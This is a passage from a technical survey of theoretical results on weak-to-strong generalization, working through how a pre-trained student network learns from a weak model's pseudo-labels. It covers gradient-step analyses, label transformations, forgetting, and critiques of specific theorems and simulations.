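w_r ← w_r + η a_r × the average over i of y_i σ′(w_r · x_i) x_i

This resembles the earlier update for the logistic loss, but without the factor g that reduces an input's influence as the fit improves. The updated weak model then labels new inputs with its numerical outputs, and the student takes one step of the same kind on these pseudo-labels.

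The student starts from

w_r = random weights + τ b_r β_h

where the numbers b_r, taken together, form a vector of length one, and τ sets the strength of the pre-trained part. So Moniri and Hassani do not analyze pre-training itself. They assume that it has placed the hard direction in the student's first layer, on the grounds that this direction is useful for many tasks. The weak model has had no such training. The results hold in the limit where d, the two sample sizes and the two widths all grow in proportion to one another.

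### Why the first step finds only the easy direction

At the start of training, the slope σ′(w_r · x) depends little on the label because a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to both β_e and β_h. Replacing the slope with its average value c leaves c times the average of y x, which is the same for every neuron.

With unlimited data, this average follows from its component in each direction:

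- Along β_e, it is the average of z σ_e(z), which is not zero because σ_e has information exponent 1. Call it c_e.
- Along β_h, it is the average of z σ_h(z), which is zero because σ_h has a higher exponent.
- Along any direction perpendicular to both, it is zero, because y does not depend on that part of the input.

The average of y x is therefore c_e β_e, and the step moves every neuron along this vector by an amount proportional to a_r. Such an update is *rank-one*, meaning that the matrix of weight changes is a single direction multiplied by a list of numbers. The approximation comes from *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022), and Moniri and Hassani extend it.

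The slope varies slightly, so a neuron does receive a small push toward β_h. For a link function with information exponent k, this push is proportional to (w_r · β_h)^{k−1}. With d = 10,000 and a typical alignment of 0.01, that gives a factor of 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3. The push vanishes as d grows, and faster for larger k.

More data in a single step can compensate, but the amount needed grows quickly. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2025) shows that about d inputs are necessary and sufficient for one step to align with the target, but only along a single direction. Learning several directions takes on the order of d² inputs. For a single-index target with information exponent k, one step needs on the order of d^k inputs. If d is 1,000 and we ignore constants, that is a million inputs for z² − 1 (k = 2) and a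 billion for z³ − 3z (k = 3). Moniri and Hassani's weak model has a sample proportional to d, which is far too small to learn the hard direction.

With a sample this small, even the estimate of the easy direction is noisy. Let β̂ be the average of y x over the sample. Its inner product with β_e approaches c_e, but β̂ also has a random part whose squared length is about d/n times the average of y². Take σ_e(z) = z and σ_h(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, so that both components have an average square of 1, and let n = 2d. The random part is then about as long as the signal, so the angle between β̂ and β_e is about 45 degrees, an alignment of 0.71 after scaling β̂ to length one. The hard component contributes half of this noise because it adds variance to the labels but, on average, does not move β̂ toward its own direction.

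### What the student learns from the pseudo-labels

After its step, the weak model's output is approximately the output of its random starting network plus a multiple of x · β̂. Neither part depends noticeably on x · β_h. For the student's update, the pseudo-labels therefore act like labels from a target with an easy direction and no hard one. Its weights become

w_r ≈ random weights + τ b_r β_h + η c a_r β̂_s

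where β̂_s is the average of pseudo-label times input over the student's sample. The inner product of β̂_s with β_e approaches a nonzero constant, and its inner product with β_h approaches zero. The step thus adds the easy direction and leaves the pre-trained part almost unchanged.

The student's estimate of the easy direction is noisier than the weak model's, because the random starting network and the student's own sampling error both add noise. Any advantage over the weak model therefore has to come from the hard direction. For example, if the weak model's activation is linear, its step size and the length of its output weights are 1, and the student also has 2d inputs, the scaled alignment with β_e falls from 0.71 for β̂ to 0.47 for β̂_s.

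### The norms in the printed statements

Moniri and Hassani state these results with the norm ‖Wβ‖, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights. The norm's square is the sum of the squared alignments (w_r · β)² over the neurons. After the weak model's step, its ‖Wβ_e‖ approaches a positive constant and its ‖Wβ_h‖ approaches zero (Proposition 10). After the student's step, both of its norms approach positive constants (Theorem 11). The May 2025 preprint and the NeurIPS 2025 version use the same norms.

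Taken literally, the claim about the weak model's hard direction is false. Each of the model's p neurons starts with a squared alignment of about 1/d with any given direction β, so the random starting weights contribute about p/d to ‖Wβ‖². This contribution does not vanish, because p grows in proportion to d. With p = d and the other constants set to 1, ‖Wβ‖² is about 1 in every direction before training. After the step, it is about 2 for β_e and still about 1 for β_h.

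Theorem 11 has the opposite problem, since random weights alone make both norms positive. A student with τ = 0 and a step size of zero would have two positive norms without having learned either direction. The printed conditions allow this because they set only upper limits on τ and the step sizes.

The proofs support the intended claims if alignment is defined differently. For Proposition 10, Moniri and Hassani show that the *gradient* has a nonvanishing component along β_e and a vanishing one along β_h, so the weak model's alignment should be measured by the change in its weights, (W − W₀)β, where W₀ is the starting matrix. The proof of Theorem 11 ends with the decomposition of the student's weights given above. Subtracting the random part leaves a component of length τ along β_h and one of length proportional to η along β_e. Both lengths are bounded away from zero if τ and the step sizes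 are.

Their 2026 paper on two gradient steps avoids the problem by measuring the inner product of the learned vector β̂ with each target direction. Each inner product approaches the first Hermite coefficient of the corresponding link function, which is c_e for the easy direction and zero for the hard one.

### From alignment to accuracy

Even with the right measure, Theorem 11 concerns only the first layer, and a useful direction there lowers the error only if the output weights use it. Moniri and Hassani do not compare the two models' test errors in this setting, so they do not prove that the student outperforms the weak model.

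Training the output weights on the pseudo-labels would not combine the two directions. The pseudo-labels are almost unrelated to x · β_h, so the best fit to them gives the hard direction almost no weight. The output weights must either come from pre-training or be trained on some true labels. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train their probe on the fine-tuned model.

The pre-trained part must also be strong enough. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2024) show in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* that a rank-one update from a constant step size lets the network learn only the linear component of the target. To learn a component of degree k, the step size must grow at least as fast as the width raised to the power (k − 1)/(2k). The student's pre-trained part is also rank-one, so the same scaling should apply to τ. With d = p = 10,000 and constants ignored,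 τ would have to be about 10 to learn z² − 1 and about 22 to learn z³ − 3z. Theorem 11 allows these values because it only requires τ to be well below √d, which is 100 here. But it also covers much smaller values, at which the student can hardly use the hard direction even though its weights contain it.

An idealized calculation shows what a gain could look like. Suppose pre-training has made the student's output exactly equal to the hard component σ_h(x · β_h), and the step on pseudo-labels adds a multiple of x · β̂_s. With the same link functions and sample sizes as before, and with each linear part scaled to minimize its error, the average squared errors are:

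| Model | Error on the easy component | Error on the hard component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Student before the step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Student after the step | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The student is better than the weak model even before it is trained on pseudo-labels, because it starts with the component that the weak model lacks. The pseudo-labels then reduce its error by another 22%. The student's error before the step is therefore an important baseline in this setting. Comparing the student only with the weak model would overstate the effect of the pseudo-labels by including what pre-training contributed.

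Moniri and Hassani prove a result about test error for a linear student with frozen features. Pre-training gives this student a direction with correlation ζ to the target direction, and its regularization (a penalty on large weights) is weaker along that direction. Its test error is lower than that of a student without this direction by an amount proportional to ζ². In simulations with 500 coordinates and an optimally regularized weak model, the student never outperformed the weak model when ζ was small, but did for larger ζ if the student's regularization was suitable. The paper simulates only linear models and not the two-direction model, so it is not known how large d must be for the limits to be accurate or how much a student would gain.

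Analyzing a single step also cannot show whether the student keeps the hard direction as training continues. Moniri and Hassani note that training too long on the weak model's labels can make the student forget it, and they suggest early stopping as the remedy. The correlation loss makes forgetting less likely because it does not penalize the student for outputs unrelated to the labels. With squared error, the factor y_i in the update becomes the difference between the pseudo-label and the student's output. If that output already contained the hard component, the difference would contain it with a negative sign, and even the first step would begin to remove it. Awano and Suzuki analyze training over many steps.

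### What a second step can add

The weak model fails to learn β_h partly because it takes only one training step. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) derive what a second step adds when a network trains on true labels. Their target is a sum of any fixed number of link functions, each with its own direction, plus noise.

After the first step, every neuron responds to x · β̂, so the slope σ′ is no longer unrelated to the label. The second gradient therefore contains several vectors,

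β̂_k = the average over i of y_i (x_i · β̂)^k x_i, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The k = 0 vector repeats the one from the first step. The others are new, but they stand out from the random starting weights only if the steps are large. Let the two step sizes grow like N^{α₁} and N^{α₂}, where N is the number of neurons and both exponents are at least 0 and below ½. The number of new vectors that stand out is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down, up to a maximum set by the degree of the activation. For α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, it is 2. For a constant first step (α₁ = 0), it is 0 for any allowed α₂. Step sizes are constant in the weak-to-strong model, so a second step on the true labels would not have given the weak model a new direction.

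Whether the new vectors point toward a hard direction depends on whether the second step reuses the first step's sample. If the sample is fresh, their alignment with every direction of information exponent above 1 approaches zero. If the sample is reused, it need not, because each input x_i has already contributed y_i x_i/n to the average β̂. The squared length of x_i is about d, so x_i · β̂ contains a term of about (d/n) y_i. The powers in the formula for β̂_k then contain powers of y_i, which can have a linear component even when y_i has none.

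For the target z³ − 3z, the alignment between the k = 2 vector and the hard direction approaches 324(d/n)², where 324 is the average of z(z³ − 3z)³. Moniri and Hassani confirmed the effect in a simulation with 40,000 inputs, 14,000 coordinates and 20,000 neurons, using the step sizes from the example above. The second most prominent direction in the weights aligned with the target when both steps used the same sample, but no direction aligned with it when the steps used fresh samples.

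Reusing the sample does not help with z² − 1. This function and all its powers take the same value at z and −z, so the average of z times any of them is zero. The limit in their theorem is therefore zero for every k. Two steps are still not enough for a signal that appears equally often with either sign, as the hard vectors do in the patch model.

The components missing from a weak model's labels thus depend on how it was trained as well as on its form. A weak model that took two large steps on the same true labels could align with the direction of z³ − 3z, and its outputs might then pass some of that component on to the student. The student cannot get the same benefit by reusing pseudo-labels that are unrelated to x · β_h, because all powers of those labels are also unrelated to it. In that case, the student has to get the hard direction from somewhere else.

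## Drawing out a direction known only up to a subspace

Moniri and Hassani's student starts with the exact hard direction in its weights, but pre-training may provide less precise information. Awano and Suzuki assume that pre-training has only narrowed a direction down to a subspace, and they ask whether the student can find the direction within that subspace by training on a weak model's labels. Their weak model has already learned the direction, so its labels contain a clear signal of it. But the weak model lacks the student's other abilities, and training on its labels could overwrite those abilities.

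### A reward made up of several tasks

The setting is reward learning, in which a model scores answers to prompts. A vector x of d independent standard normal numbers represents a prompt together with an answer. The true score is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = π₁σ₁(θ₁ · x) + π₂σ₂(θ₂ · x) + … + π_Kσ_K(θ_K · x)

Each task k has a unit-length direction θ_k, a link function σ_k with mean zero and variance one, and a weight π_k. The squared weights add up to 1. Task 1 is the task that the weak model teaches. Its link function is an even polynomial with information exponent p above 2, so p is at least 4.

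Each direction θ_k lies in a subspace V_k of dimension s = d^α, with α between 0 and 1. The subspaces may overlap. If d = 1,024 and s = 128, a random unit vector has an alignment of about 0.03 with θ₁ when drawn from the whole space and about 0.09 when drawn from V₁. Awano and Suzuki support the subspace assumption by citing Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), who extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large AI models.

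The student is a two-layer network with one group of N_k neurons for each task k. The neurons in group 1 start in random directions within V₁, apart from a very small component outside it. The neurons in every other group k already point close to θ_k. All weight vectors have length one.

The weak model is a small two-layer network that has learned only task 1. Each of its neurons has an alignment of at least 1 − ε_a with θ₁, and its output differs from the true task-1 score by at most π₁ε_o on average. Awano and Suzuki prove that such a model can be trained using only true task-1 labels. The training takes on the order of d^{p/2}s^{(p−2)/2} labels and requires the neurons to start in V₁.

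Every weak neuron must point along θ₁ because the student trains on inputs that lie almost entirely in V₁, a thin slice of the input space. A model can have a small average error over the whole space and still have a large error on that slice. The weak model's training therefore includes a filtering step, which finds the direction that its neurons have most in common and discards the neurons that point elsewhere.

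A share λ of the student's training inputs is Gaussian within V₁, and the rest come from the other tasks' subspaces. The proof needs 1 − λ to be well below 1/√s. This setup represents a student that writes its own answers to prompts about task 1. Burns and colleagues instead used existing datasets, but they found that students improved more if they first trained on unlabeled text related to the task. Awano and Suzuki interpret this training as raising λ. They add that it might also pull the neurons of other tasks toward V₁, making forgetting more likely.

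### The algorithm, line by line

Each training step uses one new input:

1. Draw an input x from the mixture, so that it almost always lies in V₁.
2. Compute the weak model's score for x and clip it, so that scores above 1/log d or below −1/log d take those values. Call the result r.
3. Turn the clipped score into the label y = r exp(r).
4. Move every neuron in every group by one gradient step on the correlation loss −y f(x), where f is the student's output. Use only the part of the step that is perpendicular to the neuron's weight vector.
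5. Rescale each weight vector to length one.

The output weights and biases never change. Because step 4 includes the groups for the other tasks, those neurons could drift toward θ₁ too.

The proof also divides the weak model's score by a temperature ρ before clipping it, a step the printed algorithm omits. The temperature is a power of log d, large enough that clipping almost never changes a score. Without this division, a clipping limit of 0.14 (for d = 1,024) would set most scores of ordinary size to ±0.14, preserving little more than their sign.

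### From a cubic drift to a linear one

Step 3 is what makes the direction easier to find. Take the fourth Hermite polynomial as the link function,

H₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

and let u be the alignment θ₁ · w of one neuron. As in the one-step analysis, a label component of Hermite degree k pushes the neuron toward θ₁ with a strength proportional to u^{k−1}. For H₄, this push, or *drift*, is proportional to u³, which is only about 0.0007 at a starting alignment of 0.09.

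The transformation changes the label to

r exp(r) = r + r² + r³/2 + …

The new ingredient is the square. Multiplying out gives

H₄² = H₈ + 16H₆ + 72H₄ + 96H₂ + 24

so the label now contains H₂. If the neuron's activation contains H₂ as well, the drift includes a term proportional to u.

Squaring H₄ helps because the result correlates with z². H₄ is 3 at z = 0, −6 near z = ±1.7 and 30 at z = ±3. It falls and then rises as |z| grows, and the two changes cancel exactly in its correlation with z². Its square is 9, 36 and 900 at the same points, so it is clearly larger for large |z|.

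A linear drift multiplies the alignment by a fixed factor in each unit of time, whereas a cubic drift barely changes it at first. With all constants set to 1 and a starting alignment of 1/√128, the alignment u becomes full after 2.4 units of time under u′ = u and after 63.5 under u′ = u³. The cubic drift also needs smaller steps, because it is weaker and the randomness of individual inputs would otherwise outweigh it.

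To measure how much a transformation can help, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues defined the *generative exponent* of a link function in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). It is the lowest information exponent that any square-integrable transformation of the label can produce. For H₄, the information exponent is 4 and the generative exponent is 2. The generative exponent cannot be 1 here because every transformation of an even function is still even. It is 2 for all even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. It can be higher for functions that are not polynomials. The paper gives an example in which both exponents are 4, and finding the direction then takes on the order of d² samples.

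*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that even when the generative exponent is as low as 2, very noisy labels can create a large gap between the number of samples that contain enough information for learning and the number that efficient algorithms need. The weak model's scores avoid this problem because they contain no random noise, only the model's errors.

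Dividing the scores by the temperature ρ also weakens the useful H₂ part relative to the H₄ part, because it divides r by ρ but r² by ρ², so the H₂ part shrinks by one more factor of ρ. For a link function of degree 4, the proof takes ρ to be at least of order (log d)³, which is about 333 for d = 1,024 if the constant is 1. At an alignment of 1/√128, u is only 128 times as large as u³, which is too little to offset a factor of 333. The proof's advantage appears only in larger dimensions, and the step counts below omit all such logarithmic factors.

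### How long the student needs

Let E be the largest of the weak model's two errors, ε_a and ε_o, and the share 1 − λ of inputs from other subspaces. Theorem 1 of Awano and Suzuki assumes that E is at most a small multiple of 1/√s. For any target error ε that is at least of order E, the algorithm then brings a constant fraction of the group-1 neurons to an alignment of at least 1 − ε with θ₁. The number of steps is of the order of the largest of

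s^{3/2}, s/ε and 1/ε².

For ε of about 1/√s, this is s^{3/2}. The count depends on the dimension of the subspace and, apart from logarithms, not on d.

The guarantee covers only neurons whose initial alignment is at least 1/√s and whose activation coefficients have suitable signs. About one in six random directions in V₁ meets the alignment condition. The theorem's failure probability shrinks only as a power of 1/log d, so it can be substantial in realistic dimensions.

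The proof tracks each neuron's alignment u and the squared length D of its component outside V₁. Early in training, u grows by a constant factor per unit of time. D can reduce the drift, but each step increases D only in proportion to D², so if D starts well below u, it falls further behind. Once u is close to 1, a smaller step size lets the remaining component outside V₁ decay.

Finding a direction in s dimensions with a linear drift usually takes about s steps. The extra factor of √s comes from the rare inputs outside V₁, which can push a neuron out of the subspace by a comparatively large amount. To control these jumps, Awano and Suzuki divide training into about √s intervals and use smaller steps. They do not prove that s^{3/2} steps are necessary, so a sharper analysis might lower the number.

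### Why the other tasks survive

Proposition 2 limits how far the other neurons move. It depends on the ratio

χ_k = N₁π_k/(N_kπ₁)

which is small if task k has many more neurons than task 1, or a smaller weight in the reward. If χ_k is at most a power of 1/log d, the alignment of every neuron in group k with its own direction θ_k falls by no more than the order of

‖w_V‖² + ε + χ_k/√s

where w_V is the part of the neuron's starting weight vector that lies in V₁. The first term comes from overlap with the taught task, the second covers the errors in the labels and inputs, and the third comes from the randomness of the training inputs.

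The ratio appears because the student averages over the neurons in each group, so a neuron in a larger group receives a smaller gradient. By the time a group-1 neuron reaches θ₁, a neuron in group k has covered only a fraction of the distance. The part of its weight vector outside V₁ also has little effect on how it responds to the training inputs.

The even link function is essential here. If the link were z³ − 3z, the cube in the expansion of r exp(r) would contain a component proportional to z. The same effect made a hard direction detectable in Moniri and Hassani's second gradient step. Here it would push neurons toward θ₁ at a constant rate, whatever their direction, making the taught task easier to learn but causing the student to lose the other tasks.

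Awano and Suzuki present the proposition as a justification for early stopping. It shows that little forgetting has occurred by the time their algorithm stops, but not that training for longer would cause more.

### How ordinary fine-tuning overwrites a similar task

For comparison, Awano and Suzuki fine-tune the same student on true, slightly noisy labels for task 1. The inputs come from the whole d-dimensional space, and the labels keep their original form. The drift toward θ₁ is then proportional to u^{p−1} for neurons in group 1 and to χ_k u^{p−1} for those in group k.

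With such a drift, a neuron with a larger starting alignment can reach θ₁ first even at a lower speed. For p = 4, the time to reach θ₁ is roughly proportional to 1/u² in group 1 and to 1/(χ_k u²) in group k, where u is the starting alignment with θ₁. Suppose θ₁ · θ₂ = 0.3 and χ₂ = 1/8. A group-2 neuron that has learned θ₂ then starts with an alignment of 0.3 and takes about 89 units of time, while a typical group-1 neuron with s = 128 takes 128. The group-2 neuron therefore reaches θ₁ first, moving away from θ₂ in the process.

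Theorem 2 makes this precise for neurons of another task whose initial alignment with θ₁ exceeds a threshold. The threshold is of order 1/√s, with a factor that grows as χ_k shrinks. If the activation coefficients of these neurons have suitable signs, their alignment with θ₁ approaches 1 no later than that of the first neuron in group 1. A constant fraction of the neurons in the affected group meet the sign condition. The labels contain no information about task k, so further training on them cannot restore its direction.

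Both results apply to the same pair of tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting only when the two directions are more similar than random directions in V₁. Weak-to-strong training tolerates that much similarity because the loss it allows depends on the squared overlap.

### The simulation

Awano and Suzuki tested the results with d = 1,024 and s = 128 on two tasks that shared the link function H₄, with θ₁ · θ₂ = 0.3. The student had 64 neurons for task 1 and 512 for task 2. They built the weak model by adding small random errors to the true parameters of a three-neuron network, rather than by training it.

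| | Weak-to-strong training | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 90% from V₁ | From the whole space |
| Labels | Transformed scores of the weak model | True task-1 scores with noise |
| Steps | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Task-1 neurons | Alignment of about 0.95 with θ₁ if they started well | Not yet converged |
| Task-2 neurons | Alignment of about 1.0 with θ₂ | Alignment of about 0.8 with θ₁ |

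The contrast is large and in the predicted direction, but several details limit what we can conclude from it. The 0.95 applies only to neurons with suitable signs and an initial alignment of at least 1/√s in absolute value. If the signs were drawn evenly, a quarter of the 64 neurons have suitable signs, and about a third of those start with enough alignment, which leaves roughly 5.

The alignment of 0.8 with θ₁ is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. Since θ₁ and θ₂ have an alignment of 0.3 with each other, a neuron halfway between them has an alignment of about 0.81 with both. A task-2 neuron at 0.8 with θ₁ may therefore still be at about 0.81 with θ₂, which would fall to 0.3 if the neuron moved all the way to θ₁. Fine-tuning had not finished, since the theory predicts that it needs about d²s, or 130 million, steps. The reported results for this run track only the alignment with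 θ₁, so they show the drift but not how much of θ₂ remained.

The printed description of the starting weights also doesn't match the results. Under that description, all neurons start in random directions within their subspaces, so the task-2 neurons would start with an alignment of about 0.09 with θ₂. But their alignment stays near 1.0 throughout training, so they must have started close to θ₂, as the theory assumes.

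Finally, the run's values are at or outside the limits of the range the theorems cover. The theory requires the share of inputs from outside V₁ to be well below 1/√s, but the share is 0.1 and 1/√s is 0.088. Theorem 2 also sets a threshold on the initial alignment, and if the two tasks have equal weight, a constant in the threshold raises it above 1, the maximum possible alignment. The run therefore supports the general mechanism but does not test the theorems under their own conditions.

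### What the student does better than its weak model

The theorem does not show that the student outperforms the weak model on the taught task. It requires the target error ε to be at least of order E, which includes the weak model's alignment error. Awano and Suzuki conclude that the student cannot get below E, but they prove only that it can get down to about that level. A student might do better by learning the average direction of the weak model's neurons, which is more accurate than a typical neuron's direction if the neurons deviate from θ₁ in unrelated ways.

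The simulation does not show this. If the random errors in the weak model's directions had a length of about 0.1, as the description suggests, the alignment of its neurons with θ₁ was about 0.995, compared with 0.95 for the student's best neurons.

The student's advantage is that it can do the other tasks. Suppose a student's output could use all the directions it has learned, and we measure squared error on the full reward. If two tasks have equal weight, the weak model's error is about 0.5 because it lacks task 2. The student's error is also about 0.5 before training, because it lacks task 1, and close to 0 afterwards. If task 1 accounted for only 20% of the squared weights, the weak model's error would be 0.8, and the student's would be 0.2 before it saw any pseudo-labels. The student's starting error is then a more informative baseline than the weak model's error, as in Moniri and Hassani's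 setting.

Unlike in the patch model, where the student learns a signal that the weak model missed, the student here learns what the weak model has already learned and keeps what it had before. The theorem still explains how labels from a specialist could draw out an ability that pre-training has only partly developed, an idea Burns and colleagues proposed for full fine-tuning.

### Is the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

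The two procedures differ in where the inputs come from, where the labels come from and whether the labels are transformed. Any of these could cause a difference in the outcome.

Awano and Suzuki defend the comparison by pointing out that, in practice, ordinary fine-tuning has a fixed set of labeled examples, whereas a weak model can label any input the student produces. They also argue that transforming the labels would not be enough for fine-tuning to catch up, because with inputs from the whole space, every algorithm needs on the order of d samples to find a direction. The student needs s^{3/2}, which is less than d if s is below d^{2/3}.

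The student avoids this limit on information because its inputs lie in a subspace where the corresponding limit is only about s. Correct labels from people on the same inputs would help the student just as much, so the advantage comes from choosing the inputs, not from having a weaker teacher.

The simulation cannot support this part of the argument. It used d = 1,024 and s = 128, which puts s above d^{2/3} (about 102). The predicted s^{3/2} (about 1,450) is therefore more than d. The run took 10,000 steps, far fewer than the fine-tuning run, but the fine-tuning run did not transform its labels.

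The defense also concerns only the number of samples and does not show that fine-tuning with transformed labels would cause forgetting. A rough calculation suggests that it might cause little. With a linear drift, a group-1 neuron's alignment must grow by a factor of about 11 to get from 1/√128 to 1. In the same time, the alignment of a task-2 neuron with θ₁, for χ₂ = 1/8, grows by a factor of 11^{1/8}, or about 1.35. This takes it from 0.3 to 0.41, while the neuron's alignment with θ₂ stays above 0.99. Much of the protection might therefore come from the transformation alone. Fine-tuning on transformed true labels, with inputs from the whole space, would test this, but the published simulation does not include this run.

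The s^{3/2} steps use pseudo-labels from the weak model, which must first be trained on true labels. For p = 4, training it by the proof's method takes on the order of d²s true labels, the same order that ordinary fine-tuning of this student would need. Transforming the labels could let the weak model train on fewer true labels as well. As analyzed, though, the whole procedure saves true labels only if a suitable weak model already exists.

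### The output weights

All three results describe directions in the first layer. Awano and Suzuki do not analyze the training of the output weights, so they do not prove that the student's scores become more accurate than the weak model's.

Fitting the output weights to the weak model's scores would fail here for the same reason as in Moniri and Hassani's setting: it would drive the other groups' output weights toward zero. Such methods also usually reset the neurons' biases first, which would destroy the functions the other groups had learned. Awano and Suzuki suggest discouraging changes to the output weights and biases with a penalty like the one that keeps a language model close to its original behavior during alignment training. They leave the analysis to future work.

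## Must the student be pre-trained?

Awano and Suzuki's student starts with some of its neurons in the right subspace, and Moniri and Hassani's starts with the hard direction in its weights. Oh and colleagues' student starts from random filters and still learns the hard signal. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call pre-training "the essential prerequisite" for weak-to-strong generalization. They support this with theorems about a single neuron and experiments on language models at many stages of pre-training.

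### One neuron and one enlarged direction

The true function, the weak model and the student all have the form f(w · x), with the same link function f and a weight vector w of length one, so they differ only in the direction of w. The true direction is θ, and the weak model has a tilted direction θ_weak. The weak model's pseudo-labels f(θ_weak · x) contain no random noise, so all their errors come from the tilt.

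The inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 + λ along a unit vector v and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. Yao and colleagues model pre-training as *principal component analysis* (PCA), which estimates v by finding the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary the most. The student starts from this estimate, so pre-training helps only if v is close to θ, as measured by their alignment ρ = v · θ.

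PCA can detect v from αd unlabeled inputs once αλ² exceeds 1. For λ = 1 and α = 10, its estimate has an alignment of about 0.90 with v, so the student starts with an alignment of about 0.90ρ with θ.

The student then takes one gradient step on the squared error for each new pseudo-labeled input and rescales its weight vector to length one after every step. The number of steps is also proportional to d. The link function has an information exponent of at least 3, as z³ − 3z does.

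### Why a random start fails

Yao and colleagues show in Lemma 3.2 that if a neuron starts in a random direction and trains on a number of samples proportional to d, its final alignment with θ goes to zero as d grows, even if the labels are true. A student that cannot find the direction from true labels is unlikely to outperform a weak model already partly aligned with it.

The lemma comes from Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*. They study ordinary training on true labels and prove three results for this kind of data:

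- From a PCA start, the neuron recovers the target with only slightly more than linearly many samples.
- From a random start, it fails with fewer than about d² samples if the information exponent is at least 3.
- If the enlarged direction is the target direction itself, a random start can fail even when the number of samples grows like a fixed power of d, however high the power.

The second result reflects the weak push toward a direction that a neuron barely detects.

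The third result is more surprising, since enlarging the target direction might seem to make it easier to find. A short calculation for f(z) = z³ − 3z shows what happens. With λ = 1 and v = θ, the average loss of a neuron with alignment u is

36 + 9u² − 66u³ + 13.5u⁴ + 7.5u⁶

The loss is zero at u = 1, but for small u the term 9u² dominates and training pushes the alignment back toward zero. This term appears because a neuron that turns toward v receives inputs with more variance, so its outputs grow before they match the labels well enough to compensate. The neuron starts to move toward θ only if u exceeds about 0.093. In 10,000 dimensions, a random start is usually far below that threshold, and a larger sample hardly helps because the average gradient points the wrong way. Only a very unlikely run of random steps could carry the neuron past the threshold. For some other link functions,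 greater variance makes the outputs smaller, so the failure theorem for random starts also needs a condition on f².

In the same example, though, a linear function of v · x explains 27% of the variance in the true labels, because z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z only when z has variance 1. Linear regression on Cd inputs, for a large enough constant C, would therefore find the direction that the neuron misses.

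So the training method is partly responsible for the failure. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) proves a similar failure for gradient training that ignores the covariance of the inputs, and shows that a step similar to batch normalization fixes it. In the calculation above, dividing w · x by its standard deviation would keep the average squared output constant and remove the 9u² term. The paper also shows that adjusting the gradient by the inverse covariance can reduce the required sample size from slightly more than d³ to slightly more than d.

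Other changes to training can help even without an enlarged direction. A second large step on the same sample can align a network with the direction of z³ − 3z, and suitably transforming the labels can give them a component linear in z. Lemma 3.2 therefore applies to one common training procedure and does not rule out every student with random starting weights.

### A region where the gradients point back to the truth

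Near θ, the same procedure works much better. Theorem 3.3 of Yao and colleagues describes a region of unit vectors w whose alignment with θ is at least some threshold τ. Let L_pseudo be the average loss on the pseudo-labels. Everywhere in the region,

∇L_pseudo(w) · (w − θ) ≥ μ‖w − θ‖² − φ‖w − θ‖

The constant μ measures how strongly the true loss curves upward around θ, and φ bounds the difference between the gradients on pseudo-labels and on true labels. If the student's distance from θ exceeds φ/μ, the right side is positive and an average gradient step has a component toward θ. Within that distance, the weak model's bias can outweigh the curvature.

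The threshold τ does not depend on d, but a randomly initialized student has an alignment of about 1/√d, so in high dimensions it starts outside the region. Good pre-training can put the student inside it.

The region that the proof guarantees is small. With λ = 0.05, Yao and colleagues calculate an angular radius of about 6.1 degrees for a smoothed ReLU link function, and 2.7 and 0.6 degrees for two link functions from which they removed the linear part. These are worst-case values, but the theorem's other conditions depend on them. In the ReLU example, the published condition on λ would require at least 71,000 unlabeled inputs per dimension for PCA to place the student in the region.

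Theorem 3.5 then bounds the student's expected squared distance from θ after T steps:

E‖w_T − θ‖² ≤ r^T(2 − 2τ) + (1 − r^T)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²) + a term that vanishes as d grows

Here r = 1 − δμ/d, the step size is δ/d, and G is a constant that limits the size of the gradients. The bound starts at 2 − 2τ, the squared radius of the region, and moves toward the second bracket as training continues. The theorem requires δ to be small and φ to be at most μ√((1 − τ)/2). These conditions make the second bracket smaller than the first.

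### Does the bound show a gain over the weak model?

Yao and colleagues present the theorem as proof that weak-to-strong generalization is possible after suitable pre-training. The theorem shows a gain only if its bound is below the weak model's squared distance from θ, which we can check directly from the published formulas.

Let D be the distance between θ_weak and θ, and suppose first that θ_weak lies in the region. A student with the weights θ_weak would reproduce every pseudo-label, so its training gradient would be zero. Substituting w = θ_weak into Theorem 3.3 gives

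0 ≥ μD² − φD, and therefore φ/μ ≥ D.

The term 2φ²/μ² in the error bound is then at least 2D². Since the bound starts above its final value, it is at least 2D² at every step. If the weak model's squared distance D² is 0.001, the theorem cannot guarantee that the student's squared distance is below 0.002.

Now suppose θ_weak lies outside the region. The student starts inside it, so even before training on pseudo-labels, the student is closer to θ than the weak model is. The theorem shows that the student's expected distance from θ stays within the region's radius during training, but its advantage over the weak model came from pre-training. Yao and colleagues rely on this case in their explanation, arguing that the weak model may lie outside the region because of its limited capacity or pre-training.

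The bound does not show in either case that pseudo-labels took a student from worse than its weak model to better than it. It also limits the distance between weight vectors, whereas their definition of weak-to-strong generalization compares losses. Distance and loss can rank models differently, because the enlarged direction makes some errors raise the loss more than others of the same length. No published reply or correction appears to address these points.

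### How a gain could arise during training

The check concerns only what the bound proves, and the student may still outperform its weak model. The pseudo-labels depend on the input only through θ_weak · x, so fitting them perfectly would take the student to θ_weak. But before it gets there, the student can be closer to θ than either its starting point or θ_weak is.

If the student starts exactly at v, its average gradient always lies in the plane that contains v and θ_weak. The student therefore moves along an arc in this plane. Suppose the start and the weak model have alignments a and b with θ, and their errors are perpendicular to each other, as random errors in high dimensions nearly are. The highest alignment on the arc between them is

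√((a² + b² − 2a²b²)/(1 − a²b²))

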